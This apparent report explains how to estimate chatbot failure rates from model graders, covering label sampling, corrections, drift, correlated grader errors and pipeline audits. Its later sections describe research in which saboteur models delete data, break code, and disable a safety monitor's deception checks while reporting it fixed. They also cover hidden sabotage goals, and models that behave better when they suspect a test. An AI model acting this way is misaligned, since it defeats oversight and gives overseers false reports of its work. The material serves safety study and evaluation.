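A shop that wants to publish a failure rate based on a grader should take these steps:

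1. **Fix the population and the unit.** The shop might count conversations in one week. It then has to measure the error rates per conversation too. Zhang and colleagues had only a sensitivity for recurring patterns of failure, and they warn that it gives no more than a rough idea of how to correct a rate per conversation.
2. **Label a random sample of that population.** The sample has to include traces that the grader passed. If the shop deliberately picks more traces of one kind, it should record each trace's chance of selection and weight the results to match.
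3. **Keep the grader's verdict hidden from the people who label.** Some traces should also get a second reader. An expert who notices only half of the failures would lead the shop towards 2% instead of 4%, however many labels it collects.
4. **Hold the labels out of the grader's development.** *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that reusing the data that trained a model makes its errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. The same goes for labels used to adjust the grader's prompt.
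5. **Report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of traces behind each.** In a random sample of 400, the grader might catch 13 of 16 failures. That is 81%, but the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 93%.
6. **Publish the raw rate, the corrected rate, the method and an interval.** The interval has to include the uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the conversations. One way to get it is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of both.
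7. **Calculate the rate from the human labels alone.** If the grader doesn't make the interval narrower, the shop should publish the human estimate and use the grader for something else, such as finding conversations to read.
8. **Use separate labels for each version in a comparison.** If J is low, or differs between the versions, the shop should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most welcome result.

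## Rare failures and changing conditions

By following that checklist, the shop gets a count it can defend for one failure in one week. The same grader can still badly miscount a rarer failure, because false alarms then outnumber the real cases. Its counts can also be wrong a few months later if the chatbot, the customers, the grader or the shop's standard has changed since the expert labelled the traces.

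### When most flags are false

Suppose, as before, that the chatbot reveals another customer's address in 0.1% of conversations. The shop builds a grader for these leaks with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both better than the refund grader's. Over ten weeks, its verdicts would look like this:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **Grader passes** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
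| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are real, a precision of about 8%. The flagged rate is nearly 11 times the true rate.

Raising the sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the grader caught all 100 leaks, its precision would be only 9%. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarms would have to fall from 999 to 90, which means a specificity of 99.91%. By the rule of three, to show that the grader had reached that specificity, someone would have to read about 3,300 sound conversations and find that the grader had flagged none of them.

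The Rogan-Gladen correction is too unreliable to help here. If the shop estimated the specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall from 0.1% to just below zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends correcting a count once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In this example, the false-alarm rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate. OpenAI estimates that an even smaller share of weekly users, 0.07%, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

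### MagicSchool's 140,000 flags

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem affected MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. Its graders check the tools' answers after the fact, one grader for each failure mode, and analysts read the flags to decide whether the product needs a change. A separate system sends teachers urgent alerts about what students type.

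Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined every reported failure and did not confirm 94% of them. That leaves about 8,400 confirmed failures, or 0.3% of all evaluations. If all the unconfirmed flags were false alarms, the graders wrongly flagged about 5% of sound answers, the same rate as the shop's refund grader. When real failures are rare, most of the failures reported by graders with a fairly ordinary false-alarm rate can therefore be false alarms.

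The 94% is an approximate false-alarm figure, because the second model may have dismissed some real failures. That model also re-examined only the flags, so it could not find failures the graders had missed.

In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time establishing that the answers had not become worse.

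MagicSchool then began running some graders up to five times on the same answer, and it now alerts analysts only if every run returns a fail. Grading stops as soon as one run returns a pass, so most answers need only one run. Answers that get both fails and a pass go on a lower-priority list.

The team also chose a model for each failure mode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgements about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on maths and structure.

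Finally, the team made most of the rubrics more lenient. Depending on the grader, a failure now has to be unambiguous, dominate the answer, or be clear from the answer as a whole instead of from one item on a checklist. For example, the old sycophancy rubric failed any answer with three phrases of excessive praise close together, so it also failed warm but useful feedback. The new one fails an answer only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching.

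The researchers tested the changes on two synthetic datasets: 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary answers from Sonnet 4.5, and 570 severe failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Share of its own severe cases that each grader caught | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The softer rubrics probably caused most of the reduction in flags. When the team changed only the number of runs, from one to three, flags from three of the most important graders fell by about 40% on average. If each run wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers independently, all three would flag the same sound answer only once in 8,000, and nearly every false alarm would disappear. The much smaller drop suggests that a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

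### Why a good alarm can be a bad count

About half of the flags now deserve an analyst's attention, compared with one in 167 before. That is a big improvement for a team that wants to find and fix problems, but the share of useful flags doesn't measure how many failures the graders miss.

The severe cases are a weak test of this because the team designed each one to be unmistakable. In one, a student writes partway through an essay that they want to hurt themselves, and the answer gives feedback only on the essay. The team dropped borderline cases and those on which people and model graders disagreed, so the set largely lacks the failures that graders find hardest. The team also rejected any version of the most important graders that missed a severe case, so it tested the final versions on cases it had used to choose them.

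Some graders were tested on only 12 severe cases. A grader that catches all 12 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%. Even for a grader that catches all 79 cases in the largest set, the lower limit is 95.4%.

Requiring several runs to agree can also hide less obvious failures. If a grader catches a moderate failure 80% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 33% of the time. Real runs tend to agree, so the loss would probably be smaller, but its size can't be estimated from the 570 severe cases.

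The 49% precision figure also has problems. The team measured it on the same 2,482 answers it had used to choose its settings, and it audited the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were malformed or cut-off answers. Of the other 58 flags, 13 (22%) were real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that the unanimous rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations.

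Softening a rubric also changes what MagicSchool is counting. An answer with three phrases of excessive praise used to be a failure and now may not be, so the reported rate of sycophancy could fall even if students get just as much flattery as before. To measure a trend, the company would have to regrade its old answers with the new rubric. It would also need people to read a random sample of the answers that the graders passed, because the true total could be 50 or 400 when 43 failures have been confirmed.

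### Changes in the grader

MagicSchool's overnight drop in factual accuracy was easy to notice. Smaller changes in a grader can look like changes in the product.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that score essays. Every update made the scoring harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even between successive versions of the same model. A measure of agreement rose after two updates and fell after two others. A team therefore can't assume that a newer model will be a stricter or better grader.

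Updating a grader model can also make its scores less informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of proposals. The new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed.

The shop can detect such changes with an anchor set, a fixed group of traces that people have already labelled. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regrading these traces regularly. Because the traces and their human labels stay the same, any real shift in the grader's scores on them must come from the grader. If the flagged rate rises in live conversations but not on the anchor set, the chatbot or its customers have probably changed.

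Keeping the same model version also helps, while the vendor still offers it. When the shop has to switch, it should run the old and new graders on the same traces and measure the new one's error rates before using its counts.

### Changes in the conversations

A grader can become less accurate even if nobody updates it. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift, a loss of agreement with people as the incoming cases change. An anchor set of old conversations will not reveal the drift if the grader still does well on them but badly on new ones.

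The traces that graders judge can change in length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of traces, but 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long traces probably differ in other ways too.

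Even a much smaller difference could mislead the shop. Suppose its refund grader has a specificity of 97% on short conversations and 87% on long ones. When the expert labelled the calibration set, 80% of sound conversations were short, so the overall specificity was 95%. The shop then starts selling furniture, and half of its conversations are now long. Overall specificity falls to 92%, while sensitivity stays at 80% and the true failure rate stays at 4%.

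The grader now flags 10.9% of conversations. If the shop corrects this with the old error rates, it gets 7.8%, and it will think that wrongful promises have nearly doubled. Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the error, which in this report's terms is:

error = [true rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / old J

Here it is 0.96 × 0.03 / 0.75, or 3.8 percentage points. The same thing can happen when two systems produce different kinds of traces. Fiedler found that shared error rates could reverse a comparison between models.

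Measuring error rates separately for each kind of trace takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated traces into 48 groups by length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of traces fell into groups with at least five successes and five failures to learn from, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 8 points. A random human audit of 12% of the traces being measured kept the error at about 2 points throughout.

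### Changes in the standard

People's standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of AI models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, and the average rise was 1.4 points a month. Someone tracking only one of these models could have concluded that it was getting worse. Subtracting, for each model, the change seen on pairs that didn't include it reduced the average rise to 0.2 points a month.

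The shop could check whether its expert's standard has changed by having the expert relabel 200 old conversations without seeing the earlier labels. If the expert first faulted 10 and now faults 20, the standard has become stricter. A chart that mixes old and new labels would then show a decline in quality that never happened. An anchor set with frozen human labels can't reveal this change in standard, so the shop needs both checks.

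A written policy can change suddenly. If the shop extends its return window from 30 to 60 days, many promises that used to be wrong become right. To compare results from before and after the change, the shop has to record which policy each label follows and relabel some old traces.

### Two corrections, two answers

When conditions change, whether old labels are still usable depends on what stayed the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two common assumptions. The first, used by the Rogan-Gladen correction, is that the grader's error rates stay the same. The second is that each verdict, whether it flags a failure or not, is as likely to be correct as before.

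These assumptions can give very different counts. In the refund grader's original table, 46% of flags were real and 1.1% of passed conversations contained a failure. Suppose the flagged rate later rises from 8.75% to 12.5%:

- With stable error rates, the failure rate is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 10%.
- With verdicts that keep their meaning, it is 0.125 × 46% + 0.875 × 1.1%, or 6.7%.

The 10% figure would be right if a faulty update made the chatbot promise more refunds but the failed conversations looked the same as before. The 6.7% figure would be right if customers brought more of the difficult requests that the grader tends to flag, and the chatbot handled each kind of request as well as before. We can't tell which of these happened from the flagged rate alone.

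Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier:

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True rate | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming stable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Meaning of the scores | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Meaning of the scores | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

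Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but its estimate was useless under the wrong one, where the strong classifier was off by at most seven points. A better grader is therefore worth having even when a correction is available, because the shop may not know which assumption holds.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is meant to ensure that a given score from the grader still corresponds to the same failure rate when the mix of conversations changes. It needs a grader that gives each trace a probability of failure instead of a yes or no.

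Suppose the grader gives a 20% chance of failure to each conversation in a large group, of which two thirds are short and one third are long. If 10% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones fail, the overall rate is 20%, so the grader looks well calibrated. If the mix then changes so that half of the conversations are long, the true rate rises to 25%, but the grader's average stays at 20%. A multicalibrated grader would give 10% to the short conversations and 40% to the long ones, so its average would rise to 25% without recalibration.

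Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a version of this condition that can be written as:

|average of c(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ α

Here y is the human label for trace x, p(x) is the predicted probability, and c(x) marks a group, for example with 1 for long conversations and 0 for the rest. The condition must hold for every group on a chosen list, and α is the largest error allowed. Software searches for a group where the predictions are too high or too low, adjusts them, and repeats until the condition holds for every group.

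*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased count when only the mix of inputs changes. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias when a language model classified political texts from four countries.

The calibration labels have to cover the ways the new conversations might differ. If they leave out length, the furniture problem remains. The method also assumes that a given kind of conversation fails as often as before, so the shop would need new labels to notice a chatbot update that caused more failures in the same kinds of conversation.

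### When the raters don't resemble the users

The people who label a sample can also be unrepresentative. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its customers would find a reply rude. Half of its customers are over 50, but only 20% of its paid raters are. If younger people find 4% of replies rude and older people 10%, customers would find 7% of replies rude on average, but the raters' average is 5.2%.

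Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for this by combining predictions with weights:

estimate = average predicted rating for real use + average of weight × (human rating − predicted rating) in the labelled sample

The predictions come from a model trained on the human ratings, with help from a grader prompted to answer as a person of a given age or background. The weights give more influence to underrepresented people and conversations, and adjust for raters skipping some items, as they may when content is upsetting.

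In the shop's case, each older rater gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, and each younger one 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. Suppose the prediction model is poor and predicts 5% for everyone. The estimate is then:

5% + 0.8 × 0.625 × (4% − 5%) + 0.2 × 2.5 × (10% − 5%) = 7%

If the predictions are right for both age groups but the weights are wrong, the correction averages out to zero and the estimate is again 7%. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

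The researchers tested the method on two sets of chatbot conversations with simulated sampling problems. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 93% of the time on one set and 86% on the other, compared with 0% and 1% for the tuned prediction-powered method. On the first set, GPT-5's ratings stood in for human ones, so those results are weaker evidence about real raters. The method also assumes that a given kind of person would rate a given kind of conversation the same way in both settings. If nobody over 50 rated any conversations, weighting the other ratings could not recover that group's opinions.

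The table below shows when each method can work.

| What has changed | Method | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| How common the failure is | Rogan-Gladen with old labels | The grader's sensitivity and specificity |
| The mix of conversations | Multicalibration | The failure rate within each kind of conversation |
| Who rates, or which conversations they rate | Doubly robust estimation | How each kind of person rates each kind of conversation |
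| The grader, or something unknown | New labels from a random sample of current traces | Nothing, if the labels follow the current standard |

### Labelling more of the flags

New labels are the safest choice, but random sampling is inefficient when a failure is rare. A random sample of 1,000 from the 100,000 conversations in the address example would contain one leak on average, and 37% of the time it would contain none.

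The shop can use the grader to find more leaks for the same effort. It reads a larger share of the flagged conversations, keeps a random sample of the passed ones, and then weights each group back to its real size. Suppose it finds the following:

| | Conversations | Read | Conversations each one represents | Leaks found | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 250 | 4.4 | 21 | 91 |
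| Passed | 98,911 | 750 | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 21 | 91 |

The weighted estimate is 0.09%, close to the true rate of 0.1%. Without the weights, it would be 21 out of 1,000, or 2.1%. The engineers also get 21 real leaks to study instead of one.

This split is close to the best one for this case. Under Neyman allocation, the number of labels each group gets is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here, that would be about 230 flagged conversations and 770 passed ones. A simple random sample would need about 6,000 labels, on average, to be as precise.

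The estimate is least certain for the conversations the grader passed. The grader missed ten leaks, and a sample of 750 passed conversations has only about a 7% chance of including one. If it did, that single conversation would raise the estimate from 91 leaks to 223. If it didn't, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 0.4% of the passed conversations, or almost 400 leaks. The shop should therefore report about 91 leaks among the flagged conversations and between 0 and 400 among the rest. If it had read only flagged conversations, it would have no upper limit on the number of leaks the grader missed.

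Knowing how the failure happens can narrow this range. Suppose again that addresses leak only when the chatbot opens two customers' orders, which happens in 5,000 of the conversations. Ordinary code can rule out the others, and the shop can pick its 750 passed conversations from those that remain. If it again finds no leaks, the upper limit falls from almost 400 to about 20.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a refined version of this sampling every day to measure what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from another model, according to an earlier version of the paper on the system (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Weighting the sampled items corrects for their unequal chances of selection. For three kinds of violation, the risk scores raised the share of violating items in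 the sample by 6 to 11 times. If the scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

A language model labels Pinterest's samples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, and people check a random subset. This makes daily counts affordable, but false alarms become a problem again because a wrong flag on an item that had little chance of selection carries a large weight. A single leak among the shop's passed conversations would have the same effect.

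Ameur and colleagues recommend giving every trace some minimum chance of a human audit, however safe it looks. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals checked after every new trace contained the true value at every check in only 54% of runs. Anytime-valid intervals were wider, but did so in more than 99% of runs.

A developer that can generate as many outputs as it likes can also make the failure more common on purpose. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples these amplified failures and uses them to estimate how often the original model fails. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the models and failures tested. When the amplified failures differ from those the original model produces, the method's estimates can be far too low, or far too high if one rare failure turns up and receives most of the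 weight in the estimate.

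## What is lost when the whole pipeline is automated

Every correction for rare failures or changing conditions needs people to label some traces. A company could try to replace those people with models. One model would write the list of failure modes, others would generate test conversations, grade them and check the grades, and a last one would summarise the results for the manager. Even if each model did its own job well, the summary could still leave out a serious failure.

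### How one omission passes every check

Suppose the chatbot tells customers with missing parcels to contact the courier. The courier deals only with the shop that paid it, so it won't help these customers. The chatbot's replies are polite and give a correct phone number, and the model that writes the taxonomy doesn't classify them as failures.

| Stage | What the model works from | What happens |
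|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Real conversations | It lists 12 failure modes and leaves this one out |
| Tests | The 12 failure modes | It writes 1,000 test conversations, hardly any about missing parcels |
| Grading | A rubric for each failure mode | It passes every courier reply |
| Checking | The verdicts and the same rubrics | It agrees with the grader 98% of the time |
| Summary | The totals | It reports a 2% failure rate and 98% agreement |

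The checker answered the same 12 questions as the grader, so the 98% isn't independent confirmation. A stronger checker wouldn't help, because none of those questions covers whether the courier can do anything for the customer. It would be more likely to catch this problem if it read whole conversations and noted anything wrong, though it might also mistake a polite reply and a correct phone number for good service.

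A pipeline can also lose a failure after a grader has found it. This happened in a test at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's blind audit

Anthropic audits new models for dangerous behaviour before it releases them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a model that was working against the company. Of the five models used, three were saboteurs that sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when they worked on Anthropic's own projects. The other two were benign.

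An internal version of Petri, the automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. The system scored and summarised each transcript, averaged the scores for each model and wrote an overall report. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. At five minutes per transcript, he could read 24 of them in that time, or about 1%.

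The automated report and the average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Bowman classified all five models correctly, mostly by reading transcripts with high scores for worrying behaviour. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur made the functions that check for deception and self-preservation return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, an employee pressed a saboteur to release an AI model outside the company without permission. The saboteur correctly refused, but in its private reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom later. A grader that saw only the refusal would have had no reason to flag it.

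### How the evidence disappeared

The automated system's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But the overall report left this evidence out for two of the saboteurs, whose average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Treutlein and colleagues think a large amount of unrelated, erratic misbehaviour may have obscured the evidence. All five models misbehaved more than the ones Anthropic releases.

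An average score can hide sabotage. Suppose a model has 2,100 transcripts, and sabotage raises the scores of 20 of them from 2 to 10. The average rises by 20 × 8 / 2,100, or about 0.08 points, which is easy to miss. The number of transcripts that score 10 rises by 20, which is much easier to see.

Counting high scores would also produce false leads. One of the benign models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman had to look for more examples of clear sabotage before concluding there was no pattern. Many of the incriminating transcripts also had high scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior", a category that doesn't mention sabotage. Zhang and colleagues' grader similarly classified cart problems as brand voice problems.

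The audit is strong evidence against relying on averages and a summary. It is weaker evidence that a human has to read the transcripts, because it did not compare Bowman with a second model told to read the highest-scoring ones and look for a pattern.

The result also depends on the benign models, because the hard part was telling a saboteur from a model that was merely erratic. Treutlein and colleagues say that automation alone would have succeeded if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since all three had clearly worse average scores than it did.

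In other ways the test was easier than a real case would be:

- The saboteurs acted openly some of the time. A model that only did slightly worse work than it could would leave no incriminating transcript, so an auditor would have to compare its performance across many tasks. Anthropic has not seen its automated auditors do this well.
- They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.
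- The auditing tool could read their private reasoning and write the first words of their replies. This drew out admissions that a more realistic saboteur might not make, though Bowman found open sabotage by all three as well.

The test was also small. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

### Graders that repeat each other's mistakes

A second grader from another company might catch a failure that the first one misses, but only if the two make different mistakes.

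Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a model that chooses among permitted answers and gives a confidence for each but writes no explanation. They compared it with inexpensive graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of work that people had already judged. From each of the seven sets that used mostly rating scales, they took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes, 84 in total.

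The three graders gave 252 verdicts on those 84 items, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the graders' mistakes had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have repeated it. Only ten verdicts differed, so all three graders repeated the mistake on at least 74 of the 84 items, and a majority vote could have avoided it on at most five. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it 95% of the time.

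Some of these "mistakes" are disputable. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those, so Jev and the graders may sometimes have matched a reasonable minority of the raters. But if the shop wants to know what its own expert would say, four models that agree on a different answer are still misleading.

A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, made more mistakes of its own. The graders repeated 87% of its confident errors, compared with 48% expected by chance. On essays by language learners, they gave its exact wrong answer no more often than expected by chance, but all 36 of their verdicts were wrong in the same direction. No panel that pooled the models' verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member.

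Newer models may not solve this. Rao and Callison-Burch cite 2025 research by Kim, Goel and others, which found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them, and that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable.

### When a panel's agreement stops being evidence

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measure how far a panel's shared misses exceed what chance would produce:

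lift = share of failures that every grader misses / product of the graders' separate miss rates

Suppose the shop has three graders that each miss 20% of wrongful refund promises. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is four of the week's 500 wrongful promises. If all three instead miss the same 60, or 12%, the lift is 12 / 0.8, or 15. The shop would have 56 more unanimous mistakes than it expected, and none would look doubtful because the graders agreed.

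JuryProbe treats a panel's agreement as unreliable if the lift is above 1.5, the average correlation between the graders' misses is above 0.15, and chance is an unlikely explanation according to a statistical test. All three checks require a set of known failures.

Zhou and Lin tested three small open models on short factual claims, half of which contained an altered number or name. They also gave the models a trusted source for some or all of the claims. The table shows averages for the altered numbers. With 300 claims and three models, checking everything takes 900 extra verdicts.

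| Which claims the panel checks against a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 58% | 0 |
| Those the models disagree on | 20% | 76% | 420 |
| Those the majority accepts | 0% | 58% | 454 |
| All of them | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only the claims that the models disagreed on missed the 20% of false claims that all three had accepted. Checking the accepted claims caught every false one but could not recover the true claims that the panel had rejected.

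These models are much weaker than current ones, and the sources flatly contradicted the altered claims. The result was similar with larger open models and scientific claims. The panel accepted 44 of 190 false claims, 21 of them unanimously, but only two when given the relevant paper's abstract.

Giving graders a source can also make them less accurate. Of 300 self-contradictory claims, the small panel accepted four without a source and 42 with one, perhaps because the models compared each claim with the source and neglected the claim's internal logic.

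The artificial set of self-contradictory claims was also the only one on which JuryProbe's rule consistently found no problem. On the three sets of claims from existing benchmarks, it flagged the panel in at least eight of ten random splits. A team can therefore treat a flag as a reason not to trust a panel's agreement, but Zhou and Lin have not shown that the agreement is safe to trust when there is no flag.

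### Graders that prefer their own kind

Graders that share the same mistakes miss the same failures, no matter whose output they grade. A separate bias is that a grader may be more lenient toward its own output or a related model's. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Epoch AI found it when models judged the quality of work, but Selvam and Ghosh did not find it when models checked facts.

Besides a blind audit, Anthropic's saboteur experiment used a version of Sonnet 4.5 to grade the five models, which were all variants of Sonnet 4.5. The grader found blatant sabotage by all three saboteurs and none by the benign models. Being related to the models did not stop it from recognising destructive actions, though the relation might still affect how it judges tone or the quality of an argument.

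A small bias in the grader can mislead a company that compares two chatbots. Suppose customers like both chatbots' replies equally, but the grader comes from the same model family as the first chatbot and wrongly picks the first in one of every ten comparisons that the second should win. The first chatbot then wins 55% of comparisons instead of 50%. If the company used that grader to choose each new version, its chatbot could keep moving towards replies that get high grades but that customers don't like.

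Models with different names can still be related. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the published code for training the Decider used GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and one of the graders in their study was GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family. They could not rule out shared influences for the others because the developers of Jev and the three graders do not disclose their training data.

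### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfect grader can judge only the behaviour it sees, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. One safeguard is to monitor the model in real use, often with another model that reviews its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that this safeguard may be getting less reliable. The institute's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

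The gap between tests and real use could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test conversations, the measured rate is:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 6% = 1.2%

In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, its failure rate could be close to 6%. Human labels on the test conversations would not reveal the gap, because even correct labels would give a failure rate of 1.2%. Looking only at the conversations in which the model suspected nothing would help, but 2,000 tests would contain only about 80 of these. Even if none of the 80 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be almost 4% by the rule of three.

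Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks that awareness of being tested has hidden fairly little bad behaviour in the company's models. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how the company found and removed a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The final model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, reducing it should have made the scores worse. This is reasonable evidence about one model from 2025, but Leike does not extend it to other companies' models, and later models may differ.

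### Automating safety research

The same problems are more serious in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many researchers hope that AI agents will do more of this work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could produce a convincing report that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

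Part of their argument concerns errors in individual pieces of research. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining research can also introduce errors, even if each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model has no hidden goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

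Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a dangerous hidden goal, and ten studies look for one. Each study would miss such a goal half the time and would never raise a false alarm. All ten find nothing.

- If their misses are independent, the remaining chance of a hidden goal is 0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰), or about 0.1%.
- If they always miss the same goals, ten studies are worth no more than one, and the chance is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%.

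Other sciences make such mistakes too, but later experiments usually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer could release a dangerous model before this happens. The shop is in a much better position, because a customer who doesn't get a promised refund will probably complain within days.

There are several answers to this argument. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) points out that much alignment research is experimental and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Leike expects researchers to be able to read and understand the work of an automated researcher about as capable as they are. They could also ask models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose lucky results and coding slips, but not a mistaken assumption shared by every copy of the model.

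Readers could also trust automated research less. A thousand automated papers might change their opinion no more than a few careful human ones. This protects them from overconfidence but gives up much of the benefit of automation, and they still need some way to tell how much less to trust the research.

The best evidence for automation comes from problems that people have already defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked automated researchers to reduce ten known failures, including deception, but not to find new ones, and gave them benchmarks for measuring the failures. The automated researchers' best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight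 hours and had to develop their methods in one shot.

### Planting failures to test the pipeline

A developer can measure what a pipeline misses by planting failures in it. In 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on models with behaviours that researchers had implanted:

- An investigator had to uncover a hidden goal. It succeeded 13% of the time alone, partly because it fixated on early ideas. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
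- An evaluation builder received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent looked for worrying behaviour without knowing what to expect. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The investigator's result is a counterexample to the blind audit, because combining many reports helped instead of losing the evidence. But Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal task while developing the agent, so 42% may be too optimistic. The seven-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. Current agents would probably do better at all three tasks.

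The shop could find where its pipeline loses evidence by planting 40 conversations in which the chatbot cancels the wrong order and following them through every stage. Suppose the grader mentions the problem in its notes on 30 of the conversations but fails only four, and the final summary doesn't mention wrong cancellations at all. The shop then knows that the grader can detect the problem, but that the evidence is lost in the rubrics and the summary. Testing only the grader's notes would have missed those later losses.

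Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them.

Planted failures can create false confidence if they are easier to find than real ones. When a model writes them, they may also be limited to the kinds of failure that models tend to write. Even if the pipeline found ten out of ten planted failures, its true detection rate for failures of that kind could be as low as 69%.

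### Sending doubtful cases to people

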